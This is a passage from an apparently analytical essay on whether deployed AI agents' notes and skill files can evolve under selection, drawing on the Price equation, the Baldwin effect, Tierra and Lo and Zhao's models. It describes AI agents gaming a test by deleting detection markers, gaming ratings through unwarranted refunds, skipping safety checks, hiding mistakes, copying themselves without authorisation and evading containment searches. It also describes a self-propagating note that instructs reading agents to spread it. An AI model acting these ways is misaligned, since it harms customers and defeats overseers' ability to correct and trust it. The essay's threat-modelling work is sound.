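If all five hold, running agents and their records meet the Lewontin conditions, and the people who would have to act as breeders can't see it happening. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will vary, change quickly after release and spread at different rates, and Müller and colleagues argue that they can inherit acquired traits. Both are writing about AI systems in general, so applying their arguments to the notes and skill files of deployed agents is a reconstruction. Its weakest step is the claim that nobody inspects most of the differences, which Hendrycks warns about but doesn't try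 to establish.

### Variation from use

Agents that could diverge in this way already attract a lot of interest. OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model tools and a persistent memory, launched in late 2025. By early 2026 it had 240,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026). Stars are bookmarks, so they don't measure how many agents were running. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a loop that controls when the agent acts, so it can work without waiting for its owner's next instruction.

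Suppose a publisher and a ticket reseller use the same AI agent. The publisher corrects hers whenever it emails an author without asking, while the reseller complains whenever his stops to ask. After a month, her agent's notes contain instructions to be cautious and his agent's notes contain instructions to proceed without asking, though no developer chose either habit.

Changes to the weights add more variation. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel writes that developers around the world are running millions of experiments and fine-tunes (extra rounds of training, usually on specialised data), each of which produces a slightly different model. One of these models might happen to learn to back itself up secretly whenever it can. A developer who tests models before release has at least one chance to catch this, but may never get one if an agent picks up the habit on a customer's laptop.

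Learning also produces useful variants more often than chance does. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this point to answer engineers, who often dismiss evolution as a poor algorithm because gradient descent improves a program much faster than random mutation does, and because evolution took about four billion years to produce people. The author replies that they are confusing evolution with a kind of computer program. An engineer can replace a genetic algorithm with a better one, but can't replace the physical fact that some stored patterns have effects that keep them in existence and others don't. Since computers easily correct random copying errors, new code comes mostly from computation, including machine learning. "Evolution feeds off the learning", the author writes, so its search for what works needn't be dumb.

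If a hundred agents each revised their notes at random once a day, perhaps one revision in 10,000 would make an agent better at its work, which comes to one improvement every hundred days. If the agents learned from their mistakes and one revision in ten helped, they would make ten improvements a day. Selection would then have a thousand times as many useful variants to act on. But being better at the work helps an agent's notes spread only if somebody copies what works.

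The essay makes a persuasive case that learning and selection can operate together, but it is much less persuasive about where they lead. Its author expects AI systems to converge on needs that are lethal to organic life, and expects this even of a single AI in control of everything, because selection would still act among its parts. The author assumes a fully autonomous AI that runs its own mines, refineries and power plants, and also tries to derive a prediction about particular traits from something close to a truism, that code persists if it has effects that help it persist. For now, the surest way for an AI system's code to persist is for people to find it useful.

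Hendrycks's figure of thousands of changes an hour was a warning about what might happen, not a measurement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most loops in which an AI improves itself unaided soon level off. This limits how good one agent becomes, but the argument depends on how many agents differ from one another. Ten thousand agents could all stop improving within a week and still end up with ten thousand different sets of habits, far more than the number of models any AI company releases in that time.

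It's harder to say how much of this anyone inspects. If 100,000 agents each wrote five notes a day, a company would need more than a thousand reviewers, each reading one note a minute for eight hours a day, to keep up. Software could read the notes instead, so the volume alone doesn't prove that they go unread. But the developer may have no access to notes stored on customers' own machines.

### Inheriting acquired traits

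The idea that artificial organisms would inherit acquired traits is older than language models. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1991), J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, that is, by some point between 2041 and 2091. People would design the first of these organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control, their evolution would be partly Lamarckian and therefore extremely fast. Farmer and Belin start from the same fact as Boudry and Friederich, that intelligent agents can direct evolution. Farmer and Belin infer that evolution will speed up, while Boudry and Friederich infer that it will become less Darwinian, and both could be right.

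Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". Because learning rules can evolve too, an evolvable AI could inherit any improvements its predecessors had made to how they learned, as well as what they had learned.

An AI system could also take parts from unrelated systems. Rob Brooks, who discusses the paper in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), compares this to gene exchange among bacteria, which lets a bacterium gain a useful trait without waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find suitable code and build it in. In a more modest version, an agent that keeps failing to read a certain kind of invoice searches a public collection of skill files, finds one that works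 and saves it for next time. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing weakens natural selection because it mixes lineages. But it also lets a successful skill file spread across agents that have nothing else in common, in which case it makes more sense to follow the file's lineage than the agents'.

Traits might even pass between models without anyone noticing. bturtel cites research at Anthropic on subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes its tendencies to a "student" model through training data that seems unrelated to them. Somebody still has to train the student on the teacher's data, so one running agent can't pass traits to another this way. But a developer who reads the data carefully could still miss what a new model will inherit from it.

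Fast learning makes inheritance less reliable, which is a problem for the argument. Suppose agents copy one kind of note ten per cent more often each week than the average note. If the copies stay as they are, a note that starts as one per cent of the total will reach about 59 per cent in a year. Now suppose that each week an agent has a one-in-five chance of rewriting its copy into something else. With a copying advantage $w$ and a chance $u$ of rewriting, the note can spread only if

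$$w(1-u) > 1$$

and here $1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, so the note dwindles despite its advantage. The more freely agents revise what they inherit, the larger an advantage a note needs in order to spread. Skill files are therefore better candidates for natural selection than loose memories, because many agents load them without editing them.

### Tierra and the ecosystem scenario

Müller and colleagues describe an ecosystem scenario in which nobody decides which systems should do well. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that "fitness functions are emergent, rather than human-determined". Their main evidence is decades of experiments with self-copying programs, of which Tierra is the best known.

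Tierra grew out of Core War, a game in which programs competed for a computer's memory. Steen Rasmussen added mutation to the game and saw some interesting evolution, but many of the mutants were too unstable for proper experiments, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. A year later the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, which stopped programs from writing over each other's memory. Copying errors caused mutations, and the programs competed for memory and processing time. Selection favoured only fast copying. Over the generations, programs became shorter because short programs take less time to copy, and some began to run their neighbours' copying instructions.

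These were parasites, because they needed other programs in order to reproduce. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that they were followed by hyper-parasites, programs with immunity, a primitive kind of sex, and cooperation. Ray hadn't designed any of this, and programs this simple can't have intended it. Müller and colleagues conclude that wherever programs compete to copy themselves, some will come to cheat, exploit and deceive others, however simple the programs are.

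Tierra is good evidence about what happens once programs copy themselves and nobody chooses among them, but much weaker evidence that AI agents are heading that way. Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start and had nothing else to do. A bookkeeping agent that spent its time copying itself would neglect its work, and its owner would delete it. The programs in Tierra also didn't learn. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay adds that an escaped AI would be feral, not wild. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. An AI that began as an obedient assistant might likewise keep much of its obedience.

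The closest parallel to Tierra's parasites among today's agents would be a piece of text rather than a whole agent. For example, a note could contain an instruction for any agent reading it to include the note in every summary it writes. Because agents already write summaries, the note could spread without helping anyone.

Müller and colleagues also think that some current research is "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Successful versions can become parents themselves, and the process improves both the agents' scores and their ability to modify code. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which include fixing real software bugs, and that none of the agents reproduces outside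 the experiment. He is right that this is breeding, but the experiment still shows that directed variation and selection can work together, because the language model makes directed changes, the archive preserves them and the tests select among them. People would lose control of the selection if the tests were replaced by something nobody had chosen, such as how often strangers download an agent.

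Müller and colleagues think an evolving AI could do harm without being cleverer than people. They expect the complexity needed for further evolution to be a more critical milestone than human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. According to the release, an AI that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Boudry answers that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, though he notes that early humans did wipe out several species of large animals. Rabies is a mindless replicator that can kill an individual without threatening the survival of the species it infects.

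### Imperfect containment

Evolution could also make attempts to control AI backfire. Müller and colleagues argue that any measure short of perfect containment selects most strongly for whatever evades it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria by leaving them alive.

Suppose a million copies of an escaped AI are running, and a hundred of them have a trick that usually hides them from searches. Defenders run a search that deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies and 10 per cent of those with the trick. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 90 with the trick survive, so the trick's share rises from 0.01 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the defenders repeat the search, almost 99 per cent of the remaining copies will have the trick, even though each search deletes more than 90 per cent of all copies.

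Learning in use would make this worse, because copies that learn could discover the trick by trial and error, without needing a lucky mutation. Something milder could happen in an office. Suppose the IT department deletes notes labelled "workaround" and keeps notes labelled "setup". If agents differ in how they label workarounds, and new agents start from the notes that survive, the office will end up with workarounds labelled "setup", even if no agent tried to hide anything.

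This depends on the survivors having a heritable way to evade control, which they sometimes lack. Smallpox, as Boudry mentions, is the only infectious disease people have eradicated. Vaccination never reached everyone, yet no strain of the virus evolved to evade it. Imperfect measures can therefore succeed if they work fast enough and the target can't easily evade them.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research nevertheless reports that the three scientists want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Their paper proposes gating replication and treating model variants as genetic material. Gating replication is at least imaginable for the weights of the largest models, which are huge files that need expensive computers. Doing the same for agents' notes would mean controlling all text that one agent writes and another might read.

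### Differing copies and evolving populations

The main objection to the whole argument is that copies can differ without being an evolving population. The people of a city differ in what they have learned, but those differences don't by themselves shape the next generation. If an agent's notes disappear when its owner deletes it, natural selection has nothing to accumulate, however much the agents vary. Boudry applies a strict version of this test to deception. A Darwinian explanation would require that deceptiveness be heritable, that it help agents in the environment where selection takes place, and that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations.

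Müller and colleagues don't claim that AI has met this standard. Their reply to Boudry cites one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and another in which models exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this copying "is not yet a consequence of evolution". But they argue that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario, and that the models' abilities are improving at an alarming rate. They add that the leverage an AI gains by deceiving people could help it acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

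This answer is reasonable as a warning, but self-copying supplies only part of what evolution needs. A model that makes exact copies of its weights produces no variation, like a computer virus that never mutates. Agents with private memories vary a great deal but seldom leave descendants. The combination would be more dangerous than either, because an agent that copied itself along with its memory would give each copy everything it had learned, and the copies would then learn different things.

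Agents' records can spread even if agents don't copy themselves, because people can copy the records for them. Suppose a skill file becomes popular because it halves the time software updates take. Boudry would say that its users are breeding skill files, and if they know what the file does, he has a good case. But if the file saves time by skipping a security check, its users are spreading that habit without having chosen it, much as Lewontin's experimenter tried to breed for aggression and got animals with sensitive tails.

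One could also try to make the argument without a population of agents. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris apply the idea of selection inside a single model. They ask which cognitive patterns (computations that influence what the model does) will lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns selected. In reinforcement learning, a pattern gains influence when it produces rewarded behaviour. Very different motives can produce such behaviour. One model might want reward for its own sake, another might behave well in training to gain influence for some long-term goal, and a third might have a mix of useful habits.

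If a product kept learning from its customers' ratings, the same reasoning would apply to any pattern that earned good ratings, such as a habit of playing down mistakes. This would be a reason to worry about learning in use even if agents never copied anything from each other. But the change would be transformational, because each agent would change through its own feedback. So it can't supply the population that Hendrycks's argument needs.

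Brooks has a lower standard for what counts as evolution. He thinks AI already meets the basic conditions, since people copy models, the models vary, and some variants are more likely to be reused. He doubts that this is yet one of the major transitions in the history of life, such as the move from single cells to many-celled bodies. Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could become one. Brooks's reading is fair for models in general, where developers do most of the copying, but it doesn't settle whether the memories of running agents evolve.

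Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment". For agents that share notes, an assessor could start by measuring how long the notes last, how many other agents load them, and whether the notes that spread furthest do so because of what they contain.

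## Does learning replace selection or supply it with variants?

An assessor with all those measurements would know whether some notes spread because of what they contain. But the agents would have been learning at the same time, so she would need the Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, to work out how much of a change in their behaviour came from that spread.

### The Price equation

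The equation compares a population at two times. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of some trait in individual $i$, and $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the population's average. The fitness $w_i$ is the share of the later population that descends from $i$, divided by $i$'s share of the earlier population, so the average fitness is always 1. The term $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in the trait between $i$ and its descendants. An AI instance that keeps running can count as its own descendant, and $\Delta z_i$ is then the change in its trait from learning.

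The first term, which Gardner calls selection, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term, which he calls transmission, is the average change in the trait between individuals and their descendants, with more weight on individuals that leave more descendants. Transmission covers everything except selection, so for AI systems it would include learning, retraining and copying errors.

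The equation comes from subtracting the earlier average of $z_i$ from the later average, which is the average of $w_i(z_i + \Delta z_i)$. The result is the average of $w_i z_i$ minus the average of $z_i$, plus the average of $w_i \Delta z_i$. Because the average fitness is 1, the first two averages give the covariance of $w_i$ and $z_i$, and the last average is the equation's second term.

Suppose a company's AI agents are meant to run a check before they change a customer's records. After some weeks of learning in use, half the instances skip the check in 5 per cent of tasks and the other half skip it in 15 per cent. The trait values are 0.05 and 0.15, and the mean is 0.10. Skipping the check saves time, so customers copy the careless half 1.2 times as often. The fitnesses are then $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$ and $1.2/1.1 \approx 1.091$. If every copy behaves exactly like its original, the second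 term is zero and selection alone raises the mean to

$$0.5 \times 0.909 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 1.091 \times 0.15 \approx 0.1045$$

Now suppose the developer also retrains the agents, and each round of retraining removes a fraction $c$ of any excess over 0.05. Retraining leaves the careful instances unchanged and lowers each careless one by $0.10c$. The transmission term is then about $-0.0545c$ and the selection term about $+0.0045$, so they cancel when $c$ is about 8 per cent. If $c$ is 50 per cent, the mean falls to about 0.077, even though the careless lineage has grown from half the population to 55 per cent.

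Fairly gentle retraining can therefore outweigh a 20 per cent advantage in copying. Even retraining that is too weak to outweigh selection at first will do so eventually if no new careless agents appear. With $c$ at 5 per cent, the mean rises for five rounds, to about 0.105, and then falls. By the twelfth round it is below 0.10, even if the careless lineage keeps its full advantage. This happens because selection runs out of careful agents to replace, while retraining keeps improving the careless ones. The outcome could be different if learning in use kept turning careful agents into careless ones.

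In the equation, the share of the change that counts as selection depends on when the comparison begins. Suppose all the instances originally skipped the check in 5 per cent of tasks, and half of them then learned to skip it more often. If the comparison begins before they learned this, selection has no variation to act on, so the first term is zero and the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.1045 counts as transmission.

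Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, splits the transmission term in a way that solves this problem:

$$\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i) = \mathrm{E}(\Delta z_i) + \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, \Delta z_i)$$

In the example, the first part (0.05) is how much the mean would have risen if customers had copied all the instances equally. The second part (0.0045) is the extra rise because customers preferred to copy the instances that had learned to skip the check. Learning supplies selection with variants only in the second part. That part is a small share of the total here, but it would add up if customers went on copying instances that skip the check and the copies kept what they had inherited.

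Biologists also write the equation in more than one way. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses the descendants' trait values in the covariance, which leaves an unweighted average as the second term. When retraining removes half the excess, this version gives $+0.0023$ for selection and $-0.025$ for transmission, while Gardner's version gives $+0.0045$ and $-0.027$, with the same total. Two auditors who agree on what happened to a company's agents could therefore report different amounts of selection.

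One also has to decide what counts as an individual, which for AI could be a model, a running instance or a skill file. Frank shows that the equation can be applied inside itself, with one covariance for selection between groups and another, possibly of opposite sign, for selection among the members of each group. For example, companies with careful agents might attract more customers, while staff inside each company prefer to copy whichever agents finish fastest.

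The Price equation is an identity, so it is true of any population and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. The equation is similarly useful for AI because it specifies what someone would have to record: which agents people copied, how those agents behaved, and how their copies behaved later. Like Lewontin's conditions, the equation doesn't require genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that it applies to any mode of transmission, including learning and culture.

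Frank goes further and uses the equation to show that natural selection and the training of a neural network have the same mathematical form. He writes the change in a set of parameters $\theta$ as

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the direction in which performance improves, $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the step, $\mathbf{b}$ covers influences such as momentum, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise. In a population under selection, $\mathbf{M}$ is the variation among its members. When a program trains a single model, there may be no population at all, and the program gets $\mathbf{M}$ from a formula. This makes it tempting to say that training is just another kind of selection. But the developer chooses the score that determines $\mathbf{f}$ in training, while among deployed agents $\mathbf{f}$ depends on what people happen to copy.

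### The Baldwin effect

What an agent learns can affect selection even if no other agent inherits it. Frank calls learning heritable when the learner passes on what it has learned, and nonheritable when it passes on only what it started with. If software clears an agent's memory before anyone copies the agent, the agent's learning is nonheritable.

In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution even though it is not inherited. Animals that learned a useful behaviour would leave more offspring, and their descendants might gradually evolve to do by instinct what their ancestors had to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It resembles Lamarck's theory, but offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

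Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the idea with a simulation. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene could be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ? (left to learning). Only one arrangement out of $2^{20}$, or about a million, helped an organism to reproduce, and an arrangement with 19 connections right was as useless as one with none. During its life, each organism tried random settings for its ? connections and stopped if it found the right arrangement. Its offspring inherited the question marks but not the settings it had found.

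An organism with ten genes right and ten question marks has one chance in 1,024 of finding the right arrangement on each trial, so it would succeed within a thousand trials about 62 per cent of the time. An organism with eleven genes right and nine question marks would succeed about 86 per cent of the time. Selection can therefore favour the eleventh gene. Houghton, a researcher at the University of Bristol, writes in a commentary on the simulation that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

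With learning, the simulated populations found the right arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms, but without it they never did. Mating was part of the difficulty, because when an organism with all 20 genes right mated with an ordinary partner, their offspring usually lacked the full combination. On average, such an organism would have fewer than one equally successful offspring without learning and more than one with it.

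Hinton and Nowlan chose this problem because it was extremely hard for evolution, and they said the effect would matter little for problems evolution could already solve easily. Later critics doubted even this extreme case. Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, reports that a standard population-genetics treatment can easily solve the supposedly unsolvable problem without learning. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the simulation provided some insight into the ability to learn but did not demonstrate the Baldwin effect. The simulation is still good evidence that learning can make a difference visible to selection, but it doesn't show that evolution often needs this help.

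Engineers already use the same arrangement in machine learning. One of Frank's examples is model-agnostic meta-learning, in which a program trains a model on a task and measures how well it then performs. The program discards what the model learned and adjusts only the model's starting weights, so that the model will learn better next time.

A market could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Suppose customers judge an assistant after a month of use, and developers build their next product on whichever base model did best. The developers would be selecting base models that quickly learn whatever customers reward. Deleting every customer's memory files would prevent new agents from inheriting particular habits, but it wouldn't prevent selection for models that readily acquire those habits again. If customers reward agents that hide their mistakes, each generation of models might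 learn to hide them a little sooner than the last.

### When learning hides differences from selection

Learning can also stop selection from acting on differences it would otherwise act on, which biologists call the hiding effect. Suppose one base model skips the check in 5 per cent of tasks and another skips it in 25 per cent. If both learn from a few corrections on their first day and then skip it equally rarely, customers have no reason to copy one more than the other. The difference remains in the weights and will reappear whenever someone clears the agents' memories.

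Hinton and Nowlan's simulation contains a mild version of this. Once an organism had most of its genes right, selection did little to replace the remaining question marks, the genes left to learning. An organism with three of them needs about eight random trials to find the right settings, so it does nearly as well as one with none.

Learning hides such differences less completely when it is slow or involves harmful mistakes. *No Pain, No Gain* (Mayley, 1996) includes these drawbacks in its account of when learned traits become genetically fixed. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, which reports a strong Baldwin effect in simulated agents, gives the example of an animal that is slow to learn to walk. It is more likely to die young, so selection favors changes that help animals learn sooner. Similarly, if the second base model needed a month of corrections and made expensive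 mistakes in the meantime, customers would notice and choose the first, so selection would act on the inherited difference after all.

The effect of learning on evolution also depends on how quickly fitness declines as a trait moves away from its best value. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model in which the ability to adjust during life sped up evolution when fitness fell off as $\exp(-x^4)$ with distance $x$ from the best value, but slowed it when fitness followed an ordinary bell curve. Learning therefore doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken selection, even in simple models where nobody inherits what others have learned.

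### Three ways of adapting

AI agents can inherit what others have learned, which removes the main restriction on these models. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out what happens when a population can learn, inherit and undergo selection at the same time. They don't fit the model to data from real AI systems.

Each individual in the model chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$. One could think of $a$ as going ahead without asking the customer and $b$ as stopping to ask. A lineage's behaviour $f$ is the probability that its members choose $a$. In each generation there is a probability $p$ that $a$ turns out to be the successful action, in which case everyone who chose $a$ leaves $m$ offspring and everyone who chose $b$ leaves none. Otherwise it is the other way round. All individuals face the same conditions, so a large lineage grows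 by a factor of either $mf$ or $m(1-f)$. Its expected growth, measured in logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, is

$$I_p(f) = \log m + p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one with $f = p$. If $a$ succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its members choose $a$ 60 per cent of the time. A lineage that always chose $a$ would grow quickly at first but die out the first time $b$ succeeded.

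Lo and Zhao define growth regret as the growth that a lineage loses by not behaving in the best way:

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The loss in growth is zero when $f = p$. For small gaps between $f$ and $p$, it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a lineage twice as far from the best behaviour loses about four times as much growth. The formula for this loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

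In the baseline case, $p$ changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 belongs to an adapted lineage that already behaves in the new best way, with $f = 0.60$, and never changes. All the others belong to a maladapted lineage that starts at $f = 0.40$. The growth regret of the whole population depends only on its average behaviour. That average can improve because the adapted lineage becomes more common, or because the maladapted lineage changes its behaviour. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms:

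- **Darwinian:** neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population can adapt only through selection between them.
- **Lamarckian:** the maladapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the improvement. The baseline value of $\lambda$ is 10 per cent.
- **Agent-directed:** before this learning takes place, the maladapted lineage generates $n$ variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum of half in the baseline case. An external evaluator identifies the best variant, and the lineage continues from that one.

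They ran 200,000 simulations to find how many generations each mechanism needs, on average, to reduce growth regret to a given fraction of its initial value. The agent-directed figures are for one variant per generation.

| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

In the Darwinian population, most of the time is taken up by a rare lineage becoming common. The ratio of adapted to maladapted individuals rises by a factor of 1.5 when $a$ succeeds and falls by the same factor when $b$ succeeds. Since $a$ succeeds more often, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of about 0.081 per generation. At that rate, the adapted lineage needs about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Regret falls to 1 per cent when the average gap has shrunk to about a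 tenth, which requires the adapted lineage to reach roughly 90 per cent of the population. That takes about another 27 generations, for a total close to the simulated 145.

Lo and Zhao call the initial delay the seed penalty. The rarer the adapted lineage is at the start, the longer the delay. If there are no adapted individuals at the start, a Darwinian population in this model can never adapt, but a learning population can because its maladapted individuals improve without being replaced.

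Generating more variants speeds up improvement further, but with diminishing returns. With ten variants per generation, regret falls to 1 per cent of its initial level in 3.9 generations instead of 6.2. Lo and Zhao call the third mechanism agent-directed because the agent can choose how many variants to try. If only speed matters to it, it will try as many as it can. If variants take resources to try, it will stop when another one is no longer worth the resources it uses. The agent directs its own evolution only in a narrow sense, since it doesn't choose what to aim for.

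### How selection fades

Selection operates under all three mechanisms, but it soon becomes weak under the last two. The adapted lineage grows faster only because it behaves differently from the rest of the population, and learning removes that difference. In the baseline Lamarckian case, the logarithm of the ratio between the lineages rises by only about 0.42 in total, on average. That would take the adapted lineage from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. The whole population ends up with the best behavior, but the lineage that had it from the beginning remains very rare.

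This is a clear case of learning replacing selection. The population adapts, but hardly any of the change comes from some individuals leaving more descendants than others. If the best behaviour were harmful, an investigator looking for a lineage that had taken over would find none, because nearly every individual would have learned the behaviour separately.

Learning doesn't always make adaptation faster. If the maladapted lineage closes only 1 per cent of the gap in each generation, the population takes 223 generations to reach 1 per cent of its initial regret, compared with 145 under selection alone. The Lamarckian population has selection as well as learning, but slow learning erodes the adapted lineage's advantage before that lineage has become common, and takes a long time to close the gap by itself. In the baseline case, the long-run rate of adaptation under learning exceeds the Darwinian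 rate only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 7.8 per cent.

### Learning towards the wrong target

Up to this point, learning has always moved the maladapted lineage towards the behaviour that leaves the most offspring. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose $a$ succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so that the best behaviour is 0.60, but the evaluator rewards agents for getting close to 0.50. Their theorem has three parts, and applied to this case it gives these results:

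1. Measured against the evaluator's target, the agent improves exactly as fast as it would have if the target had been correct.
2. Measured by actual growth, the agent never reaches the best behaviour. It settles at 0.50, where it loses about 0.020 in log growth per generation.
3. The population as a whole eventually recovers, because the adapted lineage keeps the behaviour that really works and outgrows the others.

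Trying more variants only gets the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, and anyone watching its scores would see steady progress. Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent got a perfect score on a test for false claims about using tools by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims.

In the third part, the remedy is natural selection, because it favors what works even when the evaluator is mistaken. It can be very slow, especially when the wrong target is close to the right one, because the adapted lineage then has only a small advantage.

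Hendrycks's argument treats selection as the danger, and the same equations can describe that case. Lo and Zhao don't make this inference, but it requires only a change of labels. Suppose 0.50 is the behaviour people intend, and training has already brought almost all agents to it. Suppose also that 0.60 is the behaviour that leads to the most copying, perhaps because agents that ask for permission less often finish more work. The evaluator is now right about what people want, but the lineage that departs from it outgrows the others, so what was a recovery in the original version becomes a gradual loss of control.

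The favoured lineage gains about 0.020 in log growth per generation over the trained one:

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020$$

If it starts as one agent in 10,000, it needs about 460 generations on average to become half the population. How worrying this is depends on the length of a generation. If a generation is a new model every three months, the process would take about 115 years, and developers would have hundreds of chances to notice it. If a generation is a day on which agents copy one another's skill files, it would take about 15 months.

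Selection can't begin until at least one agent behaves in the favoured way. Learning in use could supply that first agent, such as the ticket reseller's agent, whose notes include an instruction to proceed without asking. If other agents copied those notes, selection could spread the habit. One such set of notes would be enough to start, but it could disappear by chance before it became common.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

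This reversed case depends on the strong assumption that training never affects the favoured lineage, which keeps its behaviour for all 460 generations. If the developer retrains every agent, and each generation of the favoured lineage loses 10 per cent of its excess over 0.50, the lineage grows only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.3 in 10,000 before its advantage disappears. As in the Price equation example, modest correction is enough to counter selection if it reaches all the agents and continues. To keep its advantage, the favoured lineage would have to be somewhere the developer's training doesn't reach, such as in files on customers' own machines.

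Lo and Zhao also assume that all learners learn to do the same thing. This is reasonable for a fleet that shares its updates, but less so for agents that learn separately from owners who want different things. If some owners teach their agents to behave at 0.50 and others at 0.60, learning creates and maintains a difference between the two groups, so selection doesn't fade. If one owner in ten taught the favoured behaviour, it would reach half the population in only about 110 generations, because it wouldn't start out rare.

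That calculation assumes that copies keep learning what their originals learned. If the cautious publisher copied the ticket reseller's notes, she might correct the copy until the inherited difference was gone. Selection is most likely to matter when notes pass between owners who want the same thing, or when the new owner doesn't notice the habit that came with them.

Lo and Zhao say in a footnote that their model has no mutation. They also assume that every variant an agent tries is an improvement, and that only the size of the improvement is random. Learning in their model can therefore never produce a behaviour outside the range between the starting point and the target. Real agents misread feedback, draw the wrong lesson from a success or find a shortcut that nobody thought of. The rival claim depends on variants like these, so a model without them can't test it. The model can show how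 fast a variant would spread once it existed, and that steady learning towards a common target would usually stop it from spreading.

In the reversed case, training and copying also favour different behaviours. Whether this holds for real AI systems depends on who does the copying and why. Lo and Zhao's model defines fitness as the number of offspring, but when they apply it to AI they treat growth as the counterpart of performance. If people copy only the agents that perform as intended, as Boudry and Friederich expect while humans control reproduction, training and copying favour the same behaviour. A companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao examines a case where they may conflict, in which an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct.

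## Does learning in use stay aimed at what people intend?

A company that wants satisfied customers might have its customer-service agent learn from their ratings, but the agent can also raise its ratings by giving money away. Directed learning like this weakens the natural-selection argument only if what agents learn stays close to what people intended, and since 2025 researchers have begun to test whether it does.

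### Learning from past success

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow) through experience. They call it "misevolution" when such an agent changes in an unintended way and the result is undesirable or harmful. Most of what they call evolution is within-system adaptation, since a single agent changes and no copies compete.

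The refund case comes from their work on memory. They used AgentNet, a framework that stores an agent's past successes and failures and shows it the relevant ones for each new task. An agent running on the model Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed about as safe until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. An agent with this habit may offer refunds to customers who haven't asked for them.

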